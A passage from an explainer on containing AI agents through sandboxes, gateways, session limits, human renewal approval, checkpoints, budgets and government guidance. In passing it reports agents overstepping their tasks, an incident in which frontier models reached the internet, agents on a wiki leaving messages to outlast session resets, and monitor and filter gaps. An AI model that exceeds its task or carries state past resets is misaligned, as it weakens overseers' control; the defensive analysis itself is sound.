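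### Barriers outside the agent's machine

In Brooker's design for cloud agents, the network blocks all traffic except through a gateway, which checks every tool request against fixed rules. One example rule allows only one refund per order. A system outside the agent has to record which orders have already been refunded, or a customer could request the same refund in each new session. An agent that forgets therefore depends more on outside systems to keep accurate records.

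Anthropic uses a stronger barrier where users are less able to judge an agent's actions. Claude Code runs on developers' own machines, and its sandbox lets it read files but write only inside the project folder, with no network access by default. Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to understand shell commands, so it uses a full virtual machine. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate from outside the virtual machine and would still work even if the agent gained full control inside it.

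Stronger isolation has drawbacks. Cowork's virtual machine keeps out the security software companies use to monitor their computers, so administrators have to collect its logs afterward. In the first version, the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine but kept code execution inside.

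The established isolation software held up in all of Anthropic's products, but a network filter the company wrote itself let an attacker's upload through. Operators who build their own timer or gateway should probably expect similar flaws and test for them.

Cowork users can also let the agent change files in a folder but not delete them. This would prevent some accidents, but the agent could presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense. The user needs a backup that, unlike those at PocketOS, the agent can't reach. A backup in a separate account would survive a command that deletes the original, provided the account's credentials never enter the agent's machine. With nightly backups, the user could still lose a day's work.

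### A person who decides on renewal

To prevent endless restarts, the harness can keep an agent stopped after each session until a person has seen what changed and approved another session. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. Under that rule, a request for a new session would be denied if nobody answered it.

Reviewing each session renewal individually becomes impractical with many agents. A hundred agents in 20-minute sessions need 300 renewals an hour, which would take ten hours to review at two minutes each.

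Reviewers also get tired. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. IMDA suggests also measuring how quickly people respond. An operator could get better evidence by occasionally inserting a request that the reviewer should reject.

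Firmer barriers can reduce how often people have to approve an agent's actions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%. The company later added a mode in which an AI model approves safer actions. The model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent goes beyond its task.

Another approach is to sort tasks by how much harm they could do and whether people could reverse it. The automation company Dayos did this for its internal IT requests, according to IMDA. Its agent handles the easiest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent can diagnose the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. If the same proportions applied to the 300 renewals, people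 would have to review 90 each hour, which would take three hours of work instead of ten.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that staff reviewed each workload individually before allowing it to resume. Such review is feasible for a company's research projects, but much less so for every short session of a coding agent.

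### When the stop does the damage

Suppose an agent is converting a million customer phone numbers to a new format and reaches its time limit after 600,000. Any program that expects only one format now fails on some of the numbers. The next session, with no memory of the work, might start from the beginning and add a second country code to the numbers already converted.

A checkpoint, a saved record of the agent's progress, can prevent this. The agent converts the numbers in batches of 1,000, and the database saves each batch and the updated checkpoint together or saves neither. If the session ends mid-batch, the agent loses at most 1,000 conversions, and the next session resumes after the last complete batch.

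The agent can also make the migration reversible by writing the new numbers in a second column. The company's programs keep using the old column until somebody has checked the new one. Deleting the old column comes last, perhaps weeks later and with a person's approval. If the session ends before the programs switch to the new column, they keep working.

A checkpoint is external state, so it can weaken the reset. A page of the agent's notes could carry planted instructions past the reset, but a field that accepts only a batch number leaves little room for them. IMDA similarly recommends fixed formats over free text for messages between agents.

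A sudden stop can also leave a temporary permission in place. If an agent opens a firewall for a ten-minute test and its session ends after five, people may forget to close it. A rule that expires after ten minutes would close the firewall whatever happened to the agent. This is safer than relying on the agent to clean up, since agents in the tests described earlier often had no plan to undo temporary changes.

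A harness can give the agent time to finish safely. For example, it could allow normal work for 15 minutes, then allow only commands that save progress or remove temporary access, and end the session at 20 minutes. The agents on the German wiki used their knowledge of when sessions would end to leave messages, so the harness shouldn't give an agent any new place to write in the final five minutes.

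Cloud providers' advice on stopping agents is often about money. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each pass through the agent's loop, each task and each day. Software outside the loop should check these budgets before a model call, rather than send an alert afterward. The daily budget matters most when an agent keeps restarting. An agent limited to $2 per session could spend $144 a day if a new 20-minute session started as soon as the last one ended. A $50 daily budget would stop it after 25 sessions.

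AWS also recommends slowing agents down as they approach a daily limit and reserving sudden cutoffs for runaway sessions. This makes ordinary work more likely to finish. But a budget check doesn't detect whether the agent's last command left something half done, so a company still needs checkpoints.

OpenAI is trying to make agents stop by themselves when a task is impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rewarding models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a likely cause of the July incident more directly than a timer does, but agents may also learn to give up on tasks that are difficult but possible. It also relies on the model to stop itself, so an operator would still need an outside limit.

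### The price in repeated work

Suppose a task needs three hours of useful work, and the agent spends the first five minutes of each new session reading the project. The table also shows the total time if a person takes 30 minutes to approve each renewal.

| Session limit | Sessions needed | Total running time | Total with renewal delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 36 | 6 hours | 23.5 hours |
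| 20 minutes | 12 | 4 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 4 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| No limit | 1 | 3 hours 5 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes |

In this example, most of the delay from short sessions comes from waiting for people. The calculation also assumes that the work can be split into parts that each fit in one session. If a program's tests take 30 minutes to run, an agent with 20-minute sessions can't get the results unless a service outside the session runs the tests and saves them.

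Short sessions can save money on model calls, because the harness resends the conversation with every call. Suppose an agent starts by reading 20,000 tokens of the project and each call adds 1,000 more. A session of 100 calls processes about 7 million tokens, while five sessions of 20 calls process about 3 million, even though each session reads the project again. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference in cost. The saving disappears if later sessions repeat earlier work.

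The loss of ability under these limits is harder to estimate. In the studies described earlier, agents did better when they kept users' corrections and lessons from their own mistakes, and larger token budgets let them complete much longer tasks. These results come from different tests and can't be combined into one figure, but they suggest that strict limits on either memory or runtime can make an agent much less useful.

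Some companies want agents because they remember and keep running. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company described in IMDA's framework, has 26 agents that work around the clock with access to as much company information as possible. The agents can warn engineers if a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. As a compromise, the company gives an agent that talks to outsiders a separate memory with selected information, and employees check outside messages before the agent receives them.

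Personal agents are in similar demand. OpenClaw attracted enough interest, including experiments at Grab and Microsoft, that IMDA published a separate case study on using it responsibly. An assistant that handles a user's customer enquiries for months would be much less useful if it forgot every customer overnight.

Demand has also changed what AI companies consider acceptable. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now routinely gives Claude such access, and says this has made its developers more productive.

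The accompanying measures also delay training and require more computing. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July incident, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new form of monitoring, now mandatory for the company's most capable training runs, increases the computing they need by about 20%. With the same hardware, a 100-day run would take about 120 days.

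### What official guidance asks for

Governments have given more specific advice about what an agent can access than about how long it may run or what it may remember. IMDA's framework comes closest to linking access to sessions, recommending that an agent's authorizations generally be "scoped, time- or session-bound, non-transferable". For OpenClaw, it advises companies to "avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for extended periods", without specifying a number of hours.

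IMDA warns that an agent with access to sensitive data is riskier if it can store that data across sessions. It also suggests limiting the memory agents share. But it treats memory as a normal part of an agent and doesn't recommend erasing it after every session.

Companies don't have to follow the framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The measures in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) are also voluntary, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

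The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies, recommends controls that "interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows", but it doesn't set a maximum runtime either. It also recommends that operators monitor how agents use memory. People should approve actions such as resetting systems and deleting critical records, it says, and the agent shouldn't decide when approval is necessary. It refers readers to technical standards from NIST, the US standards agency, including its guidance on zero trust, an approach in which systems keep checking identity and permissions instead of trusting anything already inside the network.

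The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. This rule applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A timer that cuts off a migration halfway would be a poor way to meet that requirement.

The six agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would limit the damage from a single session more reliably than a short deadline would, because the agent could access little of value. It would also rule out the access to internal services that Anthropic now considers routine.
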